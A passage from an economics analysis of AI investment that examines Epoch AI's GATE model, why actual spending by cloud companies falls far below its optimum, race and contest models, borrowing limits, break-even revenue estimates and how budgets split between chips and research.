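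The solution method can also produce errors. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. The program also runs one check, in which it solves a simpler version of the problem with a single set of choices for each stage of automation. If the simpler plan produces more welfare than the detailed one, the program has missed the best solution.

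Not every optimising planner spends so much at the start. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents DICE-AI, another model with an optimal investment rate for AI. If AI only speeds up innovation, the optimal share of output invested in AI falls over time, because new ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the share generally rises, because the full benefits take decades to appear. With both effects, investment first falls and later rises.

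GATE's planner spends early, although by this reasoning one might expect it to start slowly, because the model leaves out AI's effect on general innovation. Two other assumptions probably explain much of the early spending: training accumulates without wearing out, and chips bought early make later expansion cheaper.

### Adding spillovers and doubt

GATE has optional settings that make the planner more cautious. One is a wedge, a gap between what research is worth to society and what the company paying for it receives. If the wedge is 10, the planner counts each dollar of research as ten cents. It makes one plan on that basis and does not revise it, even when technology improves faster than the plan assumed.

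Potlogea and Ho found that a research wedge hardly changes investment in 2025. They conclude that benefits going to others are probably not the whole reason companies spend so little. But this is a weak test, because ten times the research money makes progress only 38% faster in GATE, so counting a dollar as ten cents lowers the progress the planner expects by only 28%. The wedge also applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full social benefit of every chip it buys. A company forced by competition to cut its prices would lose part of the return on its chips too.

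Another setting makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. It considers several possible curves, which are identical at first but flatten at different points. When AI passes the point where a curve flattens, the planner rules that curve out. Potlogea and Ho gave it two equally likely possibilities: AI can automate at most 30% of tasks, or all of them. With this uncertainty and a research wedge of 10, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%.

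The planner keeps investing heavily because partial automation is valuable even if progress then stalls. If automation rose from 10% to 30% of tasks and then stopped, GATE's production formula would still allow output to grow by about half, provided the world had enough chips and workers could change tasks.

This setting can produce something like a wake-up without a preset date. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the probability the planner assigns to full automation jumps from 50% to 100%, which gives it a reason to invest more. However, the developers always set the true curve to the one that leads to full automation, so the simulation can't show investors cutting their budgets after AI stalls.

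Potlogea and Ho also combined both changes with a rule that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% around full automation.

### Why companies invest so much less

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the companies that pay for most AI data centres. It came to about $381 billion in 2025. GATE's optimum for that year was 66 times as high. The same companies expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026, which would be 3% of the 2025 optimum.

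One possible explanation is that investors are wrong. Potlogea and Ho suggest that people may assume the future will resemble the past, copy each other, or avoid bets whose odds they cannot estimate. The rapid rise in spending since 2024 fits this explanation, because investors who had underestimated AI would spend more as they learned. But it fits equally well if investors judged AI correctly all along and spent more because products improved.

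Companies might also expect to keep only a small part of the value they create. The simple model assumes that desired spending is proportional to both the expected prize and the probability of winning it. Under that assumption, companies would have invested $381 billion instead of $25 trillion if they expected to capture about 1.5% of the benefits. The result would be the same if they expected to capture 15% of the benefits but saw only a 10% chance that AI would succeed.

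Expected regulation and taxes would work in the same way, by reducing the payoff. To explain the difference on their own, they would have to remove more than 98% of it. That seems implausible for ordinary taxes or safety rules, although a tax on unusually high profits could make the most optimistic outcomes much less attractive to investors.

The model could also be wrong about what money can buy. GATE lets the planner buy any number of chips at a high enough price, but real factories can add only so many in a year. If production had a firm limit, the planner would stop spending more on chips once it reached it. GATE also assumes that computation alone can automate physical work, although much of that work would need robots. And it leaves out the possibility that developers run out of good training data. Each of these omissions makes early investment look more valuable than it is.

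Potlogea and Ho do not settle on a main cause. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that faster development could do. That conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap adds little support for it, because modest doubts about profits, success and supply can together account for a very large difference. GATE's optional settings test only some of these doubts.

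### Is the planner a good substitute for a market?

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and considered a planner a sensible place to start. He noted that the planner's choices would match those of a market if people could trade and insure against everything that matters, and if companies received the full benefit of their research. GATE's developers do not assume that such markets for research exist, so Golub did not read the results as a forecast of what companies will do. He recommended that the model include taxes, subsidies and other wedges on investment in general. He thought this would be easy to add and could greatly change the timing of automation.

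Golub also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. Developers ignore some benefits to others, but they also ignore harms such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. In markets where one company takes most of the profit, rivals may spend too much. He concluded that slowing AI down might be good for society.

GATE's planner never slows AI development to reduce risk, because its objective includes no harms from AI. Suppose that reaching full automation in nine years instead of ten added three percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $1,000 trillion, about nine years of world output. The expected harm would be $30 trillion, enough to cancel the benefit of the earlier automation. The $25 trillion in spending is therefore optimal only if faster AI development has no dangers.

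The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They also found it hard to get slow growth from the model, and Benzell still got 10% in 2030 with the most cautious settings the website allowed. If every permitted setting produces rapid growth, the model is little help in judging whether rapid growth will happen.

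Benzell's main recommendation was to replace the planner's saving decision with an exogenous saving rate. He thought the welfare formula did little except determine how much the world saves, and did so unrealistically. Governments can change national saving by running deficits. Full automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Users could test such possibilities directly if they set the saving rate themselves.

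Fixing total investment at the current savings rate would make GATE easier to understand, but it would not bring the optimum close to actual spending. The planner puts 24% of output into AI, less than the 27% the world saves, so it could still invest almost as much in AI. Overall investment could no longer rise when AI looks more promising, though the planner could still move money between AI and other capital.

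Fradkin objected less strongly to the single planner, since economists often use one. Benzell and Fradkin both criticised the way GATE combines tasks. It assumes that every pair of tasks is equally interchangeable, whether the pair is hedge trimming and bus driving or hair washing and hair cutting. Benzell advised users to choose settings in which tasks depend heavily on each other, because the few tasks that nothing can replace will probably hold back the economy. Potlogea and Ho report that stronger dependence between tasks usually does not prevent a large acceleration in GATE. Benzell and Fradkin still valued the model as a way for economists and AI researchers to see each other's assumptions, though they did not trust its predictions.

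### AI that speeds up its own development

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite criticism of GATE, that even its 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than what he considered most likely. He praised its account of how automation earns money that pays for more chip factories, but thought it made "fatal assumptions" about the questions that matter most for the speed of AI progress. These include how much better AI gets at research as developers train larger models, and whether advanced AI could build chip factories much faster than people can. As far as he could tell, the model in effect ignored AI that outperforms humans.

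In GATE, AI contributes to research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner afford larger research budgets. A given budget buys the same amount of research whether or not AI can do a scientist's job. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that software cannot improve itself explosively in the model unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, above 1,000% a year.

Accounting for Greenblatt's objection could raise or lower the planner's optimal spending. If AI helps to improve AI, each early advance leads to others, so the planner gains more by starting soon. But if better software could deliver most of the progress, the planner would not need to buy so many chips at extreme prices. GATE also has no separate category for the computation researchers use in experiments, which Greenblatt believed to be larger than the amount used for training. Adding it would give the planner another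 reason to buy chips, and a chip shortage could then slow software research.

Epoch AI has since studied one of these limits separately. According to its overview, *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if they cannot divide up the work and combine their results. Epoch AI listed no new version of GATE among its economic publications from late May to early October 2026.

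### What interest rates reveal about investors' beliefs

GATE does not calculate interest rates, but its formula for the required return shows why they are informative about expected growth. People who expect to be much richer in future want to spend more now, so borrowers have to offer them a high return to make them wait. With GATE's default settings, growth of 23% a year would imply a required return of about 38%.

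Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether markets expect transformative AI soon. They argued that this expectation would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill everyone, because people who expect to die have little reason to save. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI is decades away or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

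In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), transformative AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, and interest rates settle at about 35%. Long-term lenders who assigned even a modest probability to such a future would demand much higher interest than they do now, unless something else made safe bonds attractive.

Changes in interest rates around the release of new AI models are harder to interpret. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) discuss evidence from 17 releases by major AI companies, after which yields on American government bonds fell. They doubt that the usual interpretation, that investors lowered their expectations of growth, is the full explanation. Lower growth expectations would be an odd response to better AI.

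*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds models whose weights anyone can download, and finds that bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release. When open and closed models are counted together, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that each new model leads bond investors to expect faster growth.

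### Beliefs inferred from investment

GATE calculates how much a planner should invest, given assumptions about technology. Wachter and Wachter instead start with what companies are investing and calculate how much more productive AI must become for that spending to be worthwhile.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector is proportional to its productivity, so companies that want to expand more must expect a larger rise in productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar just earns its cost. Under that assumption, the roughly $1.1 trillion they project for 2027 makes sense only if AI-sector productivity rises about 2.7-fold. That figure could be an underestimate, because they count all of the five companies' 2022 spending as investment in AI, including spending on warehouses and offices. A smaller starting point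 would make the expansion larger and require a larger rise in productivity.

They then add a two-year period in which each year has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size, giving a 25% chance of no further jump, 50% of one and 25% of two. Total additional economic growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy from 8% to 39%.

Even the top of this range is well below GATE's default forecast. An additional 58% over four years, which requires both jumps to occur, is about 12% a year, while GATE predicts growth of 23% in 2027 alone. Companies' spending thus suggests that they expect a large but uncertain advance, but not that they expect nearly all work to be automated within a few years.

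The model also weakens the argument from low interest rates. Wachter and Wachter find that even these large expected gains raise the interest rate on safe loans by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty makes people value safe assets more. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. Investors could therefore take the possibility of very fast growth seriously and still lend to governments at low rates.

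Companies' spending can be used to infer how much they expect AI to improve productivity only if they invest what they expect to be profitable. If they are spending more because they fear losing to a rival, an estimate based on their budgets will be too high.

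## Spending by competing firms that need profits and finance

Companies invest in AI for different reasons than GATE's planner does. A company keeps only part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little. It can also profit by taking business from rivals, which adds nothing to total output, so competing companies may together invest too much. A company also has to pay for chips now, with revenue or with money from shareholders or lenders, even if it doesn't expect to profit from them for ten years.

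### How much of the value companies keep

A company that builds a useful AI system shares the benefit with customers, who would often have paid more than the price, and with rivals, who learn from its ideas. GATE's research wedge covers part of this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. In the simple model of desired spending, a similar share, 1.5%, would reconcile GATE's optimum with what AI companies spent in 2025.

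Estimates for AI itself are poor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab asks people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. *The Shape of The AI Economy*, an article in the Business Engineer newsletter, puts the resulting consumer surplus in the United States at about $14 billion a month and revenue at about $11 billion. Consumer surplus normally means value beyond the price, so the total value would be $25 billion, of which companies receive 44%. The article instead subtracts revenue from the surplus, as if $14 billion were the total, which implies that companies receive 79%. Revenue also has to cover running costs, so investors receive a smaller share on either reading.

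### Too little and too much investment in one model

Suppose AI creates value equal to 20 times the square root of total spending X, in millions of dollars. The best amount for society is then $100 million. Companies keep a share s of the value and divide it in proportion to their budgets, so a company that spends x earns a profit of

s × (x/X) × 20√X − x

If n identical companies each maximise this profit, their total spending is

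X = 100 × s² × (2 − 1/n)²

| Share of value that companies keep | One company | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $225 million | $324 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $56 million | $81 million |
| 20% | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |

A single company that keeps all the value it creates invests the right amount. When there are several companies, part of what each one gains from investing an extra dollar is taken from its rivals, so five companies that keep all the value spend more than three times the right amount.

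Five companies overspend if they keep more than 56% of the value. The Stanford figures can be read as putting that share at either 44% or 79%. At 44%, the five would spend about 63% of the best amount, and at 79%, twice the best amount. Such data can't yet show whether competition makes AI investment too high or too low.

### A race for one prize

Overspending is worst when the prize is fixed and one company takes all of it. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends x while its rivals spend y in total expects to earn

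V × x/(x + y) − x

In a contest among n companies for a prize worth V, a company that spends x while its rivals together spend y has an x/(x + y) chance of winning. An extra dollar raises its chance by y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until V × y/(x + y)² = 1. If all the companies spend the same amount, y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each company therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n, which is half the prize with two companies and 80% with five.

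If the prize is $1 trillion, each of five companies spends $160 billion and expects a profit of $40 billion. If all five halved their budgets, their chances would stay the same and each would save $80 billion. But if only one company halved its budget, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to 11% and its expected profit would fall to $31 billion. In the model, each company therefore has a reason to keep spending even if all of them know the total is wasteful.

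A new competitor raises total spending, though each existing company spends less. When a third company joins two others, total spending rises from 50% to 67% of the prize, while each of the original two cuts its budget by 11%.

### Patent races and AI races

Economists developed models of this kind to study patents. In Loury's 1979 model, each company commits its whole research budget at the start, and a bigger budget makes an early discovery more likely. If interest is negligible and the yearly chance of discovery is proportional to the budget, Loury's race is the same as the contest above. Lee and Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, having companies pay for research year by year until one of them succeeds. In both models, a fixed number of companies will together spend more than is best for society if the winner keeps the full value of the discovery.

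Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model differ on how a company responds to more rivals. Suppose that doubling a budget raises the yearly chance of success by 41% and that interest is negligible. Going from two companies to five then cuts each company's budget by 36% in Loury's model, where companies commit the money at the start. It raises each company's yearly spending by 78% in Lee and Wilde's model, where companies pay only until the race ends and so risk less by spending faster. AI development has both kinds of cost, since companies commit to data centres years ahead but pay researchers and rent extra computation as they go.

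Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Each team in their model has a given level of capability and can give some of it up to make its AI safer. The team with the most capability left wins, and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if the team neglected safety. More teams or better information about rivals can make a disaster more likely. Teams in the model have no budgets, so competition reduces safety without changing spending. A forecaster who looked for a race only in spending data could miss this effect.

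*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models competition among households instead of companies. Each household's share of future AI labour depends on its share of wealth when advanced AI arrives, so households accept lower returns on capital to gain a larger share of that labour. Golub's review for Epoch AI compares competition for future monopoly profits to a research subsidy. GATE could represent this competition by counting each dollar spent on research as more than a dollar, the reverse of its existing wedge.

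### Where the contest fits AI badly

The formula gives the same total spending when several companies profit from AI at once, as long as each company's market share, rather than its chance of winning, equals its share of spending. Total spending falls only if companies get some of the market regardless of what they spend. For example, if customers who don't want to depend on one supplier divide 60% of the market equally among five companies, the companies compete only for the other 40%, and together spend 32% of the prize instead of 80%.

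The prize is smaller if rivals can copy the winner. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, compares AI to airlines, which have high costs, intense competition and small margins. It also reports that China's Zhipu AI can now match American models at finding security bugs, though American products are still better at other tasks. If a $1 trillion prize consists of ten equal years of profit and rivals catch up after one year, the winner gets only $100 billion. Five companies that foresee this will spend $80 billion in total instead of $800 billion, and some may prefer to wait and copy.

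Falling prices can also reduce the revenue that firms compete for, but only if use grows too slowly to make up for them. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* considers a thousandfold fall in the computing cost of AI queries over ten years, or about 50% a year. If people used AI only for chat, companies could end up with far more data centres than they need. In a separate forecast, Goldman Sachs expects the number of tokens (units of text) that models process to rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year, as customers adopt AI agents. With that growth, revenue would still rise by about 11% a year if prices per token fell by 50% a year, but it would shrink if they fell by more than 55% a year.

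### How a borrowing limit ties spending to revenue

The contest model assumes a company can spend whatever its chance of winning justifies. But lenders look at the cash a company already earns, because few of them would finance a 20% chance of winning $1 trillion.

Suppose lenders allow a company to owe up to three times its yearly cash flow, and the company invests all its cash flow and borrows as much as it can. Leaving out interest, its budget is

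investment = cash flow + 3 × increase in cash flow

Last year the firm's cash flow was $100 billion and its debt $300 billion. This year its cash flow rises to $120 billion, so it can borrow another $60 billion and invest $180 billion. The table shows what it can invest next year.

| What happens next year | Cash flow | Change in debt | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow grows another 20% | $144 billion | +$72 billion | $216 billion |
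| Cash flow stops growing | $120 billion | 0 | $120 billion |
| Cash flow falls by 10% | $108 billion | −$36 billion | $72 billion |
| Cash flow stops growing and lenders cut the limit from 3 to 2.5 | $120 billion | −$60 billion | $60 billion |

Investment falls by a third when cash flow stops growing. If lenders also lose a little confidence, it falls by two thirds, even though the company earns as much as before. In practice, long-term bonds slow the fall, because lenders can refuse new loans but cannot demand early repayment. A company with unused borrowing capacity can also keep investing for a while.

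A limit on one company's funding also affects its rivals' spending. If one of two companies racing for $1 trillion can raise only $100 billion, the other's best budget falls from $250 billion to $216 billion, because it has less competition to beat. Total spending falls from $500 billion to $316 billion.

Borrowing limits also make companies' budgets a less reliable guide to their beliefs about AI. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest AI investors risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, but their model assumes that financing adjusts without friction. If companies want to invest more than they can raise, their budgets understate how much they expect from AI.

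### How the largest companies pay for expansion

Until recently, the largest cloud companies were far from any such limit. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that the debt of the five largest would reach $433 billion that year, only 0.75 times their operating cash flow of $577 billion. The bank thought their debt burden was getting lighter. It expected their capital expenditure to reach $632 billion in 2029, but their plans for 2026 already exceed that.

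By August 2026, the outlook was very different. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will all have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, because their capital expenditure will exceed the cash their businesses generate. It forecasts no recovery before 2029. The companies are covering the shortfall by issuing debt and shares, signing leases and setting up joint ventures. Some also guarantee a minimum value for assets, so they bear the loss if a data centre is worth less.

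According to Bank of England figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), AI-related bond issues by the largest cloud companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If all that money went into new investment, it would pay for more than a third of the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

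Bonds are only part of what the companies have promised to pay. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the six companies' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees total just over $4 trillion. Microsoft's leases that have not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Such commitments make spending less flexible, because a company that loses confidence can cancel its future plans but still has to honour the contracts it has signed. British railway shareholders similarly had to pay for their shares even after prices fell.

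The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when a supplier invests in its own customer. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the company's cloud services, the cloud company's revenue rises by $10 billion without any money from outside. A lender that treated this revenue as ordinary cash flow would lend too much. Monitor Daily describes such investments linking OpenAI, Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle, but reports S&P's view that the four largest cloud companies still have plenty of cash and little net debt.

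The amount that lenders will provide probably matters more than the interest they charge. Meta paid at least one percentage point more on the debt for one data-centre project, which it kept off its balance sheet, than on its ordinary bonds. An extra percentage point on all $305 billion of the 2026 bonds would cost the companies about $3 billion a year. If they couldn't sell the bonds at all, their budgets would shrink by the full $305 billion.

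Goldman Sachs estimates that cash flow and the bond market could together support up to about $1.4 trillion of capital expenditure in an extreme case, according to Økonomisk Ugebrev, a Danish financial newsletter. S&P's forecast for 2027 is already more than 90% of that. Spending could therefore reach a financial limit well before the ceilings in Davidson's model, unless revenue grows or companies find other investors.

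### The revenue needed to break even

In September 2026, Goldman Sachs calculated how much the six companies must earn from their AI investments of 2026 and 2027, which it expects to total $1.73 trillion. 赵's article *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains the method. About 70% of the money buys chips, servers and networks, which the bank assumes will last five years. The rest pays for land and buildings, whose cost it spreads over 15 years. Running costs come to about $34 billion a year.

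The bank finds that the companies need $920 billion of revenue between 2028 and 2030 to break even, and $1.42 trillion for a 15% return. 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) gives a similar break-even figure of about $300 billion a year, from another Goldman analyst. The left column below uses the bank's assumptions, and the right column shows the same calculation with chips that last only three years.

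| Yearly amount, 2028–30 | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $276 billion | $438 billion |
| Running costs | $34 billion | $34 billion |
| Revenue needed to break even | $310 billion | $472 billion |
| Profit before interest and tax for a 15% return | $164 billion | $164 billion |
| Revenue needed for a 15% return | $474 billion | $636 billion |

If chips last three years, the revenue that would have earned a 15% return with a longer chip life only just covers costs. GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year is closer to the three-year life.

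The 15% return is also less demanding than it sounds, because it is calculated on only half of the $1.73 trillion, which gives an after-tax profit of about $130 billion a year. Counting half is a reasonable way to allow for depreciation, but a 15% return on the full amount would require revenue of about $640 billion a year, even with five-year chips.

### The bubble argument and its answer

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings believe that revenue will arrive too late. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that they find a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what the six companies have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI. Many of the chips will lose their value after about five years. To justify the investment, AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple next year and then, presumably, stay at least that high for a decade. Cummings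 still expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies' revenue in 2030 will be about $800 billion less than they need that year. In January 2026, a Goldman Sachs team led by Ben Snider doubted that profits would be high enough to justify the spending (Fortune, 2026). The team expected growth in AI investment to slow during the year, but it sped up.

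By September, Goldman Sachs was more optimistic. 钛媒体's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？* reports that the bank expects money invested in AI over the next 18 months to earn good returns overall. The bank gives three main reasons. Investors increasingly agree that spending in 2023–25 is paying off, and computing services now sell for well above the bank's long-run price assumption, as 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports. Customers have also placed $1.69 trillion of orders with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the revenue those three need in 2028–30 is about 59% of that.

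Those orders are weaker evidence than they look because many come from a few AI developers that can pay only if investors keep funding them. If investors lost confidence, the orders and the cloud companies' borrowing capacity could fall at the same time. But some developers' revenue is growing very fast. Peck reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, with an operating loss of nearly twice that, and that its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the second quarter of 2026.

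| | Bubble argument | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Too low, because revenue comes after many of the chips have lost their value | Good overall, and 15% if the new equipment earns about $474 billion a year |
| Main evidence | Nearly $1 trillion more spent than earned since 2024 | Returns on earlier spending, high prices for computation and a large order book |
| What would show it wrong | Revenue reaches the required level by 2028–30 and older chips keep earning | Chips last three years, customers cancel orders or prices for computation collapse |

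Computing prices are the easiest of these to watch. Morgan Stanley estimates that renting out AI chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing capacity. Goldman's 15% return requires $11.6 billion, and breaking even requires about $7.5 billion. Rental income could therefore fall by about half before returns dropped to 15%, and by about two thirds before they reached zero. These margins would be much smaller if chips lasted only three years.

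### When confidence decides the outcome

*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which high share prices can be justified and still collapse. Companies in the model invest more when the market values their capital above the cost of replacing it. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, stays level while AI takes over work from people, and falls again once AI reaches its limit. The return investors require also falls, because AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it.

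The economy can settle at either of two stable levels, where the return on capital matches what investors require. One has little capital and no AI, and the other has a lot of capital and widespread AI. If investors become optimistic, share prices jump, companies build more and the economy moves towards the higher level, where profits and low interest rates justify the earlier prices. If investors lose confidence on the way, investment collapses and the economy returns to the lower level, which proves the pessimists right even though the technology is the same.

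Very productive AI can remove the lower outcome, while higher borrowing costs, government deficits or chips that go out of date faster can remove the higher one. Caballero offers the model as a possibility and does not claim that it fits current share prices. His result is still a problem for endogenous forecasts, because the same technology, preferences and profit motive can produce two very different spending paths. A forecaster then has to assume what investors will believe, much as Davidson assumes a wake-up.

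A crash would not prove the bubble argument right, because lenders could stop funding data centres that would have been profitable. Companies afraid of losing to rivals could also keep building unprofitable ones. S&P's models generally assume that in 2028 revenue growth will speed up and growth in capital expenditure will slow. If the revenue comes later, the companies will need lenders to wait longer, just as many of the chips they bought in 2024 are nearing the end of their five-year life.

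## How a budget is divided between chips, research, training and use

A company with an AI budget can buy more chips, pay for research into better chips or algorithms, train a new model, or run its existing models for customers. To get the most from its budget, it should move money from uses where the last dollar adds little to uses where it adds more, until the last dollar adds the same everywhere. With this rule, a modeller can calculate the whole split from what each use achieves, instead of making a separate assumption in advance about spending on each one.

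In Davidson's example, a developer planning a $1 trillion training run could pay up to $500 billion for research that doubles the computation each dollar buys (FLOP/$). Whether the research is worth funding depends on how much a doubling costs. The semiconductor industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research, and if that budget had grown at a steady 5% a year, its total spending to date was about $1.4 trillion. With returns to research (r) of 5.2, Davidson's best guess for hardware, the next doubling of FLOP/$ requires raising that total by 14%, or about $200 billion.

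| Doubling of FLOP/$ | Cost of the research | Saving on chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Second | $230 billion | $250 billion |
| Third | $260 billion | $125 billion |

The developer should pay for two doublings but not a third. If it can stop partway through a doubling, the cheapest plan is to spend about $330 billion each on research and chips, which buys the same training run for a third less money. At that point, another dollar spent on research saves exactly one dollar on chips. This assumes an optimistic pace of research, though, because $330 billion is almost five years of the industry's research budget.

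### Estimates of the returns to research

*Takeoff speeds report* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of accumulated research. For hardware, Davidson took research spending data from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, adjusted it for inflation and extended it past 2015 at recent growth rates. His figures for FLOP/$ come from Cotra's Bio Anchors report and, for graphics processors (GPUs), from Epoch AI.

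| Period | Growth in FLOP/$ | Growth in accumulated research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses the GPU figure, but it seems to compare progress in GPUs alone with research on all kinds of chips. GPU research probably grew faster than chip research overall. If all GPU research grew at 14% a year, as Nvidia's research budget did from 2005 to 2021, r would be only about 2.

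The software estimate rests on weaker data. OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months until 2020, so efficiency grew at 52% a year. Besiroglu's count of researchers implies that inputs to computer vision grew at 20%, which gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, following Cotra, who thought progress would be slower on a task nobody had done before than on a standard test with quick feedback. He also suspects that people measure progress mainly in the areas where it is fastest. But some new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, which would make 1.25 too low. In his simulations, r can range from 0.8 to 5, and using 2.5 instead of 1.25 would bring full automation forward by about three years.

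Newer estimates of software returns fall in the same range. Cunningham and colleagues combine an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year with evidence that AI companies' research staff and computing power also roughly tripled, which gives an r of 1. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly progress across the whole development process, which would raise r to 2.1 if research inputs only tripled.

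*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90% ranges together span 0.4 to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill treat researchers as the only input. Adding computation should raise r, yet Cunningham and colleagues include it and get a lower estimate. The difference probably comes from the data, since Ho and Whitfill count researchers who have published papers, while Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of leading companies.

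Chan and colleagues also explain why all such estimates could be too high. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind most language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If budgets for chips stopped growing, the same research might achieve less.

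### The best shares in a simple case

Suppose that effective compute is proportional to

chips × H^5.2 × S^1.25

where H and S are spending on hardware and software research. Spending 1% more on chips raises effective compute by 1%, while 1% more on hardware research raises it by 5.2%. The last dollar in each use adds the same amount when spending is proportional to the exponents, which add up to 7.45. The best shares are therefore 70% for hardware research, 17% for software research and 13% for chips. This split gives about eight times as much effective compute as dividing the money into three equal parts.

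The table shows how other estimates of r change the answer. GATE's figures are its long-run ratios of progress to research spending.

| Source of the estimates | r for hardware | r for software | Hardware research | Software research | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 5.2 | 1.25 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Hardware returns of 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 1.25 | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| Hardware returns of 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 1.25 | 66% | 19% | 15% |
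| GPU research grew as fast as Nvidia's | 2 | 1.25 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| GATE | 1.8 | 0.44 | 56% | 14% | 31% |

Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, inferring how much each input adds to research from its share of a company's research budget. If the company buys its research as cheaply as it can, each input's share equals the percentage gain in research from having 1% more of that input. If the company misjudges these gains, its budget still reflects what it believes they are.

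### Why real budgets look nothing like this

In the simple case, the recommended split is $5.20 of hardware research for every dollar spent on chips. When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry spent about 13 cents on research per dollar of chips sold.

Part of the difference exists because the simple case treats research as if it started from nothing each year. In the trillion-dollar example, counting the $1.4 trillion of past research cuts the best share for new research from 84% to 50%. But research also remains useful after the year it is done, so a full calculation has to include later purchases of chips.

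Let C be yearly spending on chips and R the accumulated total of research, both growing at a rate g. An extra dollar of research saves r × C/R dollars on this year's chips and the same amount in every later year. If investors require a return of ρ, that stream of savings is worth r × C/(ρR) today. Research is worth paying for until this value falls to one dollar. Keeping R at that level as it grows takes yearly research spending of

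C × r × g/ρ

With 5% growth and a required return of 10%, the best level of spending on hardware research falls to $2.60 per dollar spent on chips. The table includes two more adjustments.

| Assumption | Hardware research per dollar of chips |
|---|---|
| Simple case | $5.20 |
| Research accumulates and keeps paying off | $2.60 |
| Results also take five years to reach the market | $1.60 |
| Physical limits also halve r | $0.80 |
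| Actual spending | $0.13 |

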